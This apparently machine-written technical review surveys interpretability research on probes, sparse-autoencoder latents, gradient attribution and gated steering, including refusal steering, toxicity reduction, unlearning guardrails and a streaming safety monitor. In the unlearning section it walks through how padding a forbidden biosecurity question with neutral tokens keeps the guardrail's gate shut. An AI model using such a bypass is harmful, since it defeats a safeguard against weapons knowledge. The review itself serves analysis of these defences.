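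In 2021 the usual way to find neurons for a grammatical property was to train a probe, rank the neurons by their importance to it, and test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top k neurons. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that the probe's accuracy in this test depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. To separate the two, they gave each classifier the rankings from other methods.

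The experiments compared a linear probe with a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer in M-BERT, a multilingual model whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. On some properties, the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian classifier also seemed to memorise more, because the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random labels was smaller. Yet with small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. A gate's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has found the best features. A fairer test compares several feature rankings using the same classifier.

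Antverg and Belinkov then edited the neurons and recorded which words the model predicted. They added a third ranking, which needs no probe and orders neurons by the difference between their class averages.

Setting neurons to zero did surprisingly little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. They had more success with shifting each neuron j towards its average for another class, such as the past tense:

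new hⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ · (past average − present average)

αⱼ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. An edit counted as successful if it changed the property but kept the lemma, so an edit to tense could turn "makes" into "made" but not "make" or "prepared". Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender at layer 2 succeeded on 37 per cent of words, while setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero succeeded on none.

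The table gives success rates at layer 12, at the point where editing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of edited neurons in brackets:

| Property | Linear probe's ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

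The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate in the prediction tests, but it does worst in these experiments. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a hidden state encodes and the information the model uses overlap but aren't the same.

They also conclude that ranking neurons by the difference between their class averages finds more of the neurons the model uses. That is less certain, because the edit moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference, so this ranking tends to produce a larger edit for the same number of neurons. A comparison at equal edit size would be fairer. Zeroing and shifting give different results whichever ranking is used, so a failed ablation can't establish that a feature is irrelevant.

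### Defining the effect of an edit

Removing a latent and steering along its direction can have different effects, so it makes little sense to ask how much a latent matters without naming the edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define attribution for one specified intervention at a time. Let H be the hidden states at one layer for every token after the first, F(H) the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer, and Δ(H) the edit. The attribution is

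α(Δ) = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of H, and one backward pass through the model computes it for a prompt. Suppose a latent is 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, and the output rises by 0.3 per unit of the latent on both. Removing the latent should then change the output by −0.6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so the attribution is their average, −0.3.

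This is a first-order estimate. It is accurate for small edits, but a large edit can move the hidden state to a region where the gradient is different.

### Why watching the model isn't enough

Correlations, class averages and probe weights all come from hidden states that the model produces without intervention. Guo and colleagues prove that such data generally can't determine the attribution, however one analyses them.

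Observed data may not determine how changing a feature would affect the output. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is 0 on every prompt and the output F always equals x₁. The formulas F = x₁, F = x₁ + 5x₂ and F = x₁ − 5x₂ all fit these data perfectly and give the same correlations and probes. Yet raising x₂ by 1 would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which formula is right, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect.

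Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so an edit can easily move them in a direction along which the data do not vary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and the differences between eleven points span at most ten dimensions. Typically, more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside that span.

That percentage describes small groups of prompts, and larger groups would span more directions. The proof also allows the output to be almost any smooth function of the hidden state, whereas the later layers of a trained model are one particular function. Anyone with the model can compute that function's gradient, or make the edit and observe the result. The theorem applies when only the recorded hidden states and outputs are available.

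### Three sources of error

A linear probe can be turned into a prediction about an edit by multiplying its weight by the average change in the feature it reads. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ). They prove that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

Here s is the *Stein residual*, c the *omitted-variable term* and e the *edit–gradient covariance*. Each of their three small examples isolates one term:

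| Hidden state | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Non-zero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

The second row is the most important for sparse probes. The hidden state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that both equal X on every prompt, and the output depends only on x₂. A probe that reads x₁ predicts the output perfectly with a weight of 1. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the probe's prediction by 1 but has no effect on the output, because the edit doesn't change x₂.

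When the probe's score rises by 1 in natural data, the hidden state changes by (1, 1), which is the probe's pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. The edit changes it by (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), and its dot product with the gradient, also (0, 1), gives c = 1. An L1 penalty does not favour either coordinate, so the feature on the list may be the one with no effect.

In the first row, the error comes from curvature. The cubic equals −1 at −1 and 1 at 1, so the line through those two points has a slope of 1. The cubic's slope at both points is 3, so a small push from either one has three times the effect the probe implies.

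In the third row, the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt, as in ablation. At H = 2 the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1, while at H = 0 both are zero, so the average product is −1. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average gradient, 0.5, gives −0.5. The two results differ because the edit is largest where the output is most sensitive.

In this last example, the probe gives the correct average effect of the full ablation. Setting H to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and does nothing on the others, so the average change is −0.5. The attribution is twice as large because the gradient shrinks as H falls from 2 to 0. The identity measures how far a probe is from the first-order effect, but the actual effect of a large edit may be closer to the probe's estimate or to the first-order effect.

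### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a published SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, simple addition and finding the last letter of a word. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, because a probe trained on all the prompts for a task would mostly learn to distinguish answers and lengths.

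They selected latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlations between features. For each one, they fitted a probe to a single number, the component of the last token's hidden state along the latent's decoder direction.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent–task pairs | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe's weight (median size) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
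| Correct sign for ablations, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign for ablations, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The first result means that a typical probe overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Random error in the weights can't explain this, because in 20,000 simulations where the true weight equalled the attribution, noise never produced a median ratio as low as the observed one.

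A one-feature probe is likely to overstate its feature's effect because the estimate includes the effects of everything that varies with that feature. The researchers estimate that other directions in the hidden state predict about 99 per cent of the variation in a typical selected latent's value. A sparse probe with several latents might do somewhat better by dividing the effect among them, but this experiment doesn't test one.

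The sign figures of 17 to 35 per cent are below the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The ablation removes a latent at every token after the first, while the probe reads only the last token, so a latent can have an effect when the probe predicts none. The attribution was not negligible for 548 of the 756 pairs, and in 213 of those the latent never fired at the last token, so the probe predicted no effect. Where both the probe's prediction and the attribution were above a small threshold, their signs agreed in 217 of 331 pairs, or 66 per cent, so a probe's sign is weak evidence about the direction of an effect.

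Averaging the hidden states over all positions removed most of this blindness, but the probes still overstated the effects overall.

For small steering steps on 380 latent–task pairs selected by their probe weights, the gradient-based attribution always had the correct sign and was always closer to the measured effect than the probe weight was. These steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1 per cent. A derivative should predict such small changes, so this result mainly confirms that the calculations were correct.

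In a better test, Guo and colleagues used larger steps, moving the hidden state by as much as each latent's highest observed activation. The attribution still had the right sign for about 95 to 98 per cent of the FDFI-selected pairs, but it was off by more than half its size for 4 to 24 per cent of them. At five times that distance, the error was this large for 65 to 74 per cent. A researcher who plans to steer strongly can use gradients to make a shortlist, but still needs to run the intervention at full strength.

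### Choosing a latent to edit

Guo and colleagues checked which rankings of the FDFI-selected latents put the one with the largest steering effect first in 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking by attribution did so in 16 cases, by FDFI score in 3 and by probe weight in 1. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight, on every task and model compared. Their average effect was larger than that of sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models, but smaller in Gemma 2 2B.

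In their example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first hardly changed that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter as large. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it only illustrates the problem.

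A latent ranks highly if it strongly changes the log-probability of the answer, even if removing it makes the model worse, so a highly ranked latent isn't necessarily useful. The experiment covers only one layer per model and measures effects on a fixed answer rather than on text the model writes freely. Several of the comparisons, including the one with sets of latents, were designed after the first results were known. Llama contributes only 23 pairs to the main table.

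Guo and colleagues cite *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) as evidence that a latent's activity does not necessarily predict the effect of editing it.

### Activations for detection, gradients for editing

If detection and editing work best with different features, deriving those features from different data may be better. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared several ways to build a single direction for a concept chosen in advance. The comparison covered ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters and 15 tasks, such as grammatical number, gender and the language of a text.

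Each method starts from contrasting continuations of the same text, for instance "she" and "he". One method subtracts the hidden state for one word from the hidden state for the other and averages the differences over many examples. A second averages the differences between gradients, which measure how the hidden state just before the word would have to change to make each continuation more likely. A third uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters, so it edits the model itself. Drechsel and Herbold also tried replacing the averages with a small trained encoder and decoder with a single latent, and included published SAEs for comparison.

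They scored detection by each method's worst result on several criteria, such as distinguishing the concept from neutral text and from related concepts. They scored intervention by how far an edit could raise or lower the probability of the target word without reducing a general language-modelling score by more than 1 per cent.

Averaged hidden states were best for detection, and averaged parameter gradients were best for intervention. Averaged hidden-state gradients had about twice the effect of averaged hidden states, even though both methods edit the hidden state in the same way. This advantage largely disappeared when the edit covered all layers instead of one selected layer. SAE latents had the smallest average effect of any method.

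The comparison is partly unfair to methods based on hidden states. The hidden states for "she" and "he" differ only after the word is in the text, but an edit has to work before the model produces the word. A gradient can be computed at the earlier position because the candidate word is part of the quantity being differentiated. Drechsel and Herbold tested how much this matters by choosing SAE latents from the earlier position. The latents' average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods. This suggests that position explains only part of the gap, although the test used SAE latents rather than averaged hidden states.

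Gradients have another built-in advantage because they measure what makes the target word more likely, and the intervention test measures that word's probability. The results are still informative because directions averaged over training examples worked on new examples, but it is unknown whether they would steer longer text equally well.

Drechsel and Herbold also built a hybrid that detects a concept from activations and edits the parameters using gradients. It generally did better than the corresponding encoder–decoders that used one kind of data for both detection and editing, but not consistently better than the simple averages. A gated intervention could similarly use a sparse probe to decide when to act and a separately derived direction for the edit.

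### Accurate detection without effective correction

Even a very accurate detector is of limited use if the available edits don't work. *Interpretability without actionability* tested this with 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard requiring urgent action. Qwen 2.5 7B's written answers identified only 65 of the hazards. A dense linear probe on the model's layer-23 hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

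The researchers tried to correct the missed cases in several ways. They changed concept activations in Steerling-8B, a model built with a layer of labelled medical concepts. In Qwen, they clamped 20 SAE latents associated with hazards, and they also steered the model along the difference between the average hidden states of detected and missed hazards. They call one of the steering experiments activation patching, but it adds a direction just as the other does.

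| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: clamping 20 latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected 19 cases and lost 4. This result may be too favourable, because the researchers seem to have built the steering direction from the same cases they used to test it. They also ran no random control at strength 10. At strength 5, steering gained 10 cases overall while a random direction lost 6, so the steering direction probably has some real effect.

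The paper describes a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, calculated by subtracting a detection rate of 45.1 per cent from an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. These measures aren't comparable, because the detection rate depends on the model's threshold for separating hazardous from harmless cases, while AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Both numbers are also questionable individually, because the study counted an answer as a detection only if it contained certain keywords. A refined version of this rule raised Qwen's detection rate to 72.9 per cent, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. Around 40 of the 79 "missed" cases may therefore have needed no correction, and turning one into a "detection" might only have changed the answer's wording.

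The probe's score could partly reflect its ability to recognise where a text came from. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Scoring the probe separately on each source would show how much of its 0.982 AUROC reflects medical content.

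The SAE result is the strangest. The researchers found 3,695 latents associated with hazards, yet clamping the top 20 changed nothing, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That is possible, but they rebuilt the hidden state from the SAE, and the reconstruction error alone might be expected to change a few answers, so whether the edit reached the model at all would be worth checking. The SAE was also poorly suited to this purpose, because it was trained on only these 400 cases and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active on each token.

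Despite these problems, the study shows how little a perfect gate can add to a weak edit. Steering at strength 10 would raise the number of hazards Qwen detects from 65 to 80. A gate that fired only on the 19 cases where steering helped would avoid the 4 where it hurt and raise the total to 84, leaving 60 hazards undetected. No gate could correct those misses without a better edit. The gate might also prevent false alarms on harmless cases, which these counts don't include.

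The paper suggests using the probe to flag cases for human review instead. This would use the probe's accuracy without requiring a way to correct the model by changing its hidden states.

### What a gate needs

For a hard gate, the average gain from an intervention is

gain = average of g(h) · B(h)

where g(h) is 1 if the gate fires and B(h) is the improvement the edit would make. Nothing in this formula depends on why the gate's features predict B. Suppose a patch would fix 100 out of 1,000 questions and ruin 50. Patching all of them gives a net gain of 50. A gate that fires on 80 of the fixable questions and 10 of the ruinable ones gives a net gain of 70. This would be just as true if the gate relied mainly on a latent for commas that had no effect on the answers.

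A gate can therefore work without causal features, as long as its features predict where the edit helps. Choosing features by attribution could make the gate worse by leaving out a good predictor that doesn't affect the later layers.

Benefit labels come from making the edit and measuring the result, so the non-identification theorem doesn't prevent training a gate on them. But the weights in the gate's formula are still only observational evidence about what the individual latents do, because nobody edited those latents individually.

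### When causal evidence is necessary

Anyone who wants to edit the features a gate uses needs separate evidence that editing them works. A large weight on a latent for company names is a reason to test it, but amplifying the latent could have no effect or make the answers worse.

Causal evidence is also necessary for explaining why an intervention helps. Suppose a gate fires when latent 310 is active and then steers the model. To find out whether the benefit depends on the latent, one can run the model with and without steering, and with and without the latent. The gate's decision has to stay fixed, since suppressing the latent could otherwise shut the gate and make the steering seem to fail. Here are two possible outcomes, with invented probabilities of a correct answer:

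| | No steering | Steering | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent left alone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Latent suppressed, first outcome | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Latent suppressed, second outcome | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

In both outcomes, suppressing the latent has no effect without steering, so an ordinary ablation would detect nothing. In the first, steering helps just as much without the latent, which suggests that the latent only marks where steering works. In the second, the benefit almost disappears, so steering seems to work through the latent or together with it. Suppressing a random latent with an edit of similar size would help rule out general damage from the edit as the reason for the lost benefit. Antverg and Belinkov's work also suggests trying more than one way of changing the latent before concluding that it doesn't matter.

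A gate may also have to work on inputs unlike its training data. If commas just happen to be common in the questions that patching fixes, a gate that relies on a comma latent will make mistakes when people punctuate differently. Measuring the gate's benefit on the new inputs tests this directly. When those inputs don't exist yet, the experiment above can still help identify features whose connection with the benefit may be accidental. A causal feature can also fail if its latent stops responding to the concept in a new language or format.

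Suppression experiments take fewer runs when the formula contains few latents. Each question needs two runs without suppression and two more for each latent, so a formula with five latents takes 12 runs per question, or 2,400 for 200 questions. Testing all 4,096 coordinates of a dense gate individually would take 8,194 runs per question.

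## Gates inside steering, unlearning and monitoring systems

Published gates rarely use a formula with five latents. In six systems from 2024 to 2026, the gates range from a neural network to a sum of 32 latents, and only the latter is strictly a sparse linear classifier. These differences matter most for explaining why a gate fired on a particular token, because each design allows a different kind of explanation.

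### A neural network as the gate

The least readable of the six steers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, describe the desired behaviour with two opposing prompts, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels obligatory". A small attention network compares the hidden states of these prompts with the current hidden state and proposes an edit s. A second network, the gate, determines how much of the edit to apply:

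h′ = h + λ · g ⊙ s

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate of the hidden state, and λ sets the overall strength. The gate computes g from the proposed edit and the two prompts, without direct access to the current hidden state.

Siyakumar and colleagues trained both networks together to make the desired responses more likely. The networks are shared across layers and together have 0.14 per cent as many parameters as the model they steer. According to the paper, they steer better than earlier methods and reduce hallucinations.

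The entries of g are easy to print but hard to interpret, even as a record of how much each coordinate changed, because each gate value is multiplied by a proposed change. A coordinate with a gate value of 0.9 and a proposed change of 0.1 moves by 0.09, while one with a gate value of 0.3 and a proposed change of 2 moves by 0.6. The network that proposes the edit can also output values near zero, so steering may be partly suppressed before the gate. To find which features led to a particular value of g, a researcher would need the same after-the-fact methods as for Auto-Patch's kernel machine.

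### A different strength for every token

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use a much simpler gate. Each attribute, such as "German" or "humorous", has a fixed steering direction d at every layer, and a linear formula sets the strength:

α = w·h + b

h′ = h + α·d

This gate is a dense linear probe whose score is the steering strength, α. It applies no threshold or logistic function, so α can take any value, and a negative α pushes the hidden state away from the attribute. The gate makes no yes/no decision, so a reader can only ask why the strength was high or low.

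Gurgurov and colleagues don't label the tokens where steering would help, but adjust w and b to make example texts with the attribute more likely while steering is active. The weights therefore depend on the effect of the edit, much as they would in a probe trained on benefit labels. A penalty pulls the strengths towards the best constant value, since the gates could otherwise shrink to almost nothing.

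The main test covered 126 combinations of languages and behaviours, such as humorous answers in German, on nine models. The score is a harmonic mean of how well the answer shows each attribute and how relevant the answer is, so failing at any one lowers the whole score.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting, no steering | 72.4 |
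| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The gates also did less damage to the models' other abilities than constant steering did. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering, 41.6 per cent with two attributes steered at constant strength, and 63.9 per cent with two jointly trained gates.

These improvements are large, but some of them might not come from reading the hidden state. If w were zero, each layer would still have its own trained strength b, whereas the constant-strength method uses one value for all layers. Training the gates with w fixed at zero would show how much the hidden state contributes.

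In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, the gates for one attribute contain 131,104 numbers. Plotting the steering strength α for every layer and token is more useful than inspecting these numbers directly, and Gurgurov and colleagues suggest using such plots to audit how a steering direction is used. Their plot for Arabic shows strong steering at some layers and tokens and little at others, but it doesn't identify the features that made the strength high.

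Jointly trained gates are also hard to interpret one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, separately trained gates for different attributes had the same sign at 71 per cent of layer–token positions, compared with 39 per cent for jointly trained ones. A negative strength for German might therefore mean that the text is already German enough, or that the German gate is compensating for the humour gate.

The method would also work with a sparse gate. If w were applied to SAE latents and trained with an L1 penalty, the gate would be a short formula fitted directly to the effect of the edit.

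### One direction and a threshold

Adding a refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, deal with this by adding the direction only when the hidden state passes a test. Their method, CAST, compares the hidden state h with a second direction, the condition vector c. The test measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. This simplifies to

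similarity = |h·c| / (‖h‖ · ‖c‖)

CAST resembles a dense linear probe with a threshold, but the two are not identical. A linear probe with weights c would use h·c. CAST also divides by the length of h and ignores the sign, so hidden states pointing in the direction of c and directly opposite to it get the same similarity. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a function that limits large coordinates of the projection.

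To find the condition vector, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions and took the direction along which the hidden states varied most. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and firing side (above or below the threshold) that gave the gate the best F1.

In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule this search found was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was *below* 0.048, so the gate fires when the hidden state has almost no similarity to the vector for harmful prompts. The vector separates the two groups of prompts, but its name is easy to misread as meaning that harmful prompts have the higher similarity.

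The table gives refusal rates on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not used in training:

| | Qwen 1.5 Chat | OLMo SFT | Hermes 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, without CAST | 45.8% | 53.1% | 19.3% |
| Harmful, with CAST | 90.7% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| Harmless, without CAST | 0.0% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmless, with CAST | 2.2% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts rose from about 87 to 375, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5 to 12. The figure for harmless prompts may be too favourable, because the harmless test prompts come from the same collection as the harmless training prompts and include requests like naming two countries that use the euro. Probably few of them sound dangerous, and a gate for harmful requests is most likely to be wrong on harmless prompts that do.

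In a second experiment with a better contrast, Lee and colleagues had everyday instructions rewritten to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime or health. They made a condition vector for each topic and combined the vectors into rules, such as refusing if a prompt involves hate speech or a legal opinion. They could also reverse a comparison, so that the model refused everything except one topic. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which have more in common with the other topics.

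With rules like these, a reader can see which named condition a prompt met and by how much, and can switch off the legal rule without affecting the others. But the names only describe the training examples. Each rule has thousands of weights, so if the gate blocks a harmless question as a legal one, nobody can see which hidden-state features were responsible.

### Thousands of one-number gates

CAST changes every coordinate of the hidden state when it fires. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, keeps a gate of this kind to decide whether to steer, and adds two more gates for each coordinate j:

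h′ⱼ = hⱼ + α · g(h) · mⱼ · pⱼ(hⱼ) · vⱼ

Here v is the steering vector, and mⱼ and pⱼ are each either 0 or 1.

The *separability gate* mⱼ is fixed in advance. It is 1 if the coordinate's AUROC for telling toxic from harmless examples, say, is at least seven standard errors from 0.5:

|AUROC − 0.5| > 7 · √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, as in the toxicity experiments, 0.46 and 0.54 are enough. A coordinate with an AUROC of 0.55 would therefore fail with the smaller dataset and pass with the larger one, although it is equally informative in both. The separability gate tests whether a difference is real, which is not the same as whether it is large.

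The *posterior gate* pⱼ depends on the coordinate's current value. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to the coordinate's values on toxic examples and another to those on harmless ones, and they steer the coordinate only if the toxic curve is higher at the current value. Suppose the toxic average is 1 and the harmless average is 0. If both curves have the same spread, the gate opens at any value above 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1 for toxic examples and 2 for harmless ones, the gate opens only between about −0.18 and 2.85.

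Each of these decisions is easy to check by hand, but Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 unlabeled coordinates, so every token requires thousands of decisions. GAPS uses many separate tests instead of one weighted sum, so it isn't a sparse linear classifier, and a dense gate still decides whether to steer.

The table shows the share of toxic continuations when the dense gate was DSAS, which uses a probe's output as the steering strength. For each method, the table gives the best result that kept two measures of general ability close to their original values.

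| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS and separability gate | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS and posterior gate | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS and both gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

For Gemma, toxic continuations fell from 176 out of 5,000 with DSAS alone to 24 with both gates. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the threshold of seven standard errors in this same experiment, but that probably made little difference, since thresholds from five to nine gave toxicity rates between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent. On Qwen, adding the separability gate to the posterior gate made the result worse.

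Across two models, two tasks and two dense gates, the separability gate alone improved the result in six of eight cases. This is compatible with the finding that the best predictors are often poor targets for editing, because GAPS uses AUROC only to remove coordinates from the steering vector. The vector itself determines which way and how far to push the remaining coordinates. A comparison with random masks of the same size would show whether the choice of coordinates matters, or whether a smaller edit is simply less disruptive.

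### Counting tokens with active latents

*Unlearning* methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and clamps a few latents when a prompt seems to be about the forbidden subject.

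To choose the latents, they measured each one's average squared activity on research papers about the forbidden subject and on Wikipedia articles. They kept the latents with the highest ratios between the two and, for the biosecurity test, used the 20 of these that were most active on the papers. For a new prompt x, the gate calculates

ρ(x) = (number of tokens on which at least one selected latent is active) / (number of tokens)

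The gate fires if ρ(x) is above the 95th percentile for Wikipedia passages, so it would fire on about 5 per cent of them. When the gate fires, the edit sets all 20 latents to −500 at every token.

Latents are never negative before the edit, so at least one of the 20 is active exactly when their sum is above zero. The test on each token is therefore a sparse linear classifier with 20 equal weights. The gate then counts the tokens that pass, so the gate as a whole is not a linear classifier. A token on which one latent has the value 0.01 counts as much as one on which all 20 are strongly active.

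Muhamed and colleagues prove that a threshold on ρ is the best rule for a given false-alarm rate if the relative likelihood of a prompt being forbidden depends only on ρ and never falls as ρ rises. Because this assumes that nothing else about the prompt is informative, including how strongly the latents are active, the theorem is not a reason to prefer counting tokens to using a weighted sum.

A reader can easily apply the rule by hand, marking the tokens that passed, looking up the latent responsible for each, and working out how many would have to change to keep the gate shut. A reader can also use the rule to find a way around the gate. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent and 15 of the 20 tokens in a forbidden question pass, which gives 75 per cent. Adding ten words of small talk, each a single token that activates none of the latents, lowers the share to 50 per cent, and the gate stays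 shut. An opaque gate might have a similar weakness, but finding it would take experiments.

The main test used only questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly in every order of the four answer options. The unmodified model therefore scores 100 per cent, and random guessing would score 25 per cent. RMU is an unlearning method that retrains some of the model's weights.

| Method | Biosecurity questions | Other subjects |
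|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Earlier latent-clamping method, no prompt-level gate | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the settings that removed the most biosecurity knowledge while keeping at least 99 per cent of the accuracy on other subjects.

This result depends on the gate. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped the latents without it, strong clamping removed the biosecurity knowledge but also reduced accuracy on other subjects. The gate makes this crude but powerful edit usable by keeping it away from ordinary prompts. In the medical experiment with missed hazards, by contrast, an accurate probe could achieve little because the available edits were weak.

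False alarms are therefore the main risk, and the test does little to measure them. The 305 questions on other subjects covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not ordinary biology, where a biosecurity gate seems most likely to fire by mistake. The reported percentages imply that the method lost two correct answers, both on ageing, the closest of the four subjects to biology. The cybersecurity version replaced computer science with biology, so it also left out the most closely related subject.

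Muhamed and colleagues also ran two tests where the material to forget was similar to the material to keep. In one, the model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep a fan encyclopedia about them. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. This is better evidence that the gate can be selective.

The other test is harder to explain because both sets consisted of BBC news articles from the same distribution. The score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on the articles to forget, but only from 26.8 to 25.7 on the others. It is surprising that 20 latents from an early layer could distinguish two samples of the same kind of news. The two sets may have happened to cover different topics. With so few latents, this would be quick to check by listing which were active on each set of questions.

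In a further experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 latents only by searching published descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". The resulting gates still did better than RMU and the earlier clamping method. This is much better than *AxBench* would lead one to expect, but it used a single latent for each concept, whereas a gate with 20 can still work if a few descriptions are bad. The best threshold was 60 per cent for biosecurity and 20 per cent for cybersecurity. They found these by trying a range of values, which someone with only the descriptions couldn't do.

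A gate also has to keep working if the model changes. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the biosecurity test questions, a gate applied afterwards kept accuracy low at first, but its effect gradually wore off with more training.

### A weighted sum of 32 latents

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, monitor text while a language model is writing it and stop the output if it becomes unsafe. The gate doesn't edit a hidden state. It reads the hidden states of a separate safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, as that model processes the text. At each token t, it computes

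score(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ · zⱼ(t)

and stops the output if the score is above a threshold. The sum typically covers 32 latents, and all others have zero weight. This makes it a sparse linear classifier in the strict sense. If it stops a response, a reader can list the 32 contributions at that token and calculate which of them would have had to be lower for the response to continue.

The weights come from a formula instead of a fitted probe:

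wⱼ = (unsafe average − safe average) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

Fang and colleagues compute the averages and standard deviations over labelled examples, using the latent's maximum in each one. They keep the latents with the highest values.

Like any selection by class averages, this formula leaves out latents that only cancel noise, and the signs of its weights aren't misleading. But it considers each latent separately, so it can select three near-duplicates, and the score then counts the same evidence three times.

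The weights are also a poor guide to which latents contribute most to the score. Doubling all of a latent's values would double its averages and standard deviations, leaving its weight unchanged, but its contribution would double. With a weight of 0.8, a latent that reaches 2 on unsafe tokens adds 1.6 to the score, and one that reaches 20 adds 16.

The table gives the average F1 on three sets of prompts and three sets of responses:

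| Method | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, after reading the whole text | 84.4 | 77.7 |
| Best streaming monitor trained on labelled tokens | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Weighted sum of 32 latents | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Random forest on 10,000 latents | 90.4 | 82.0 |

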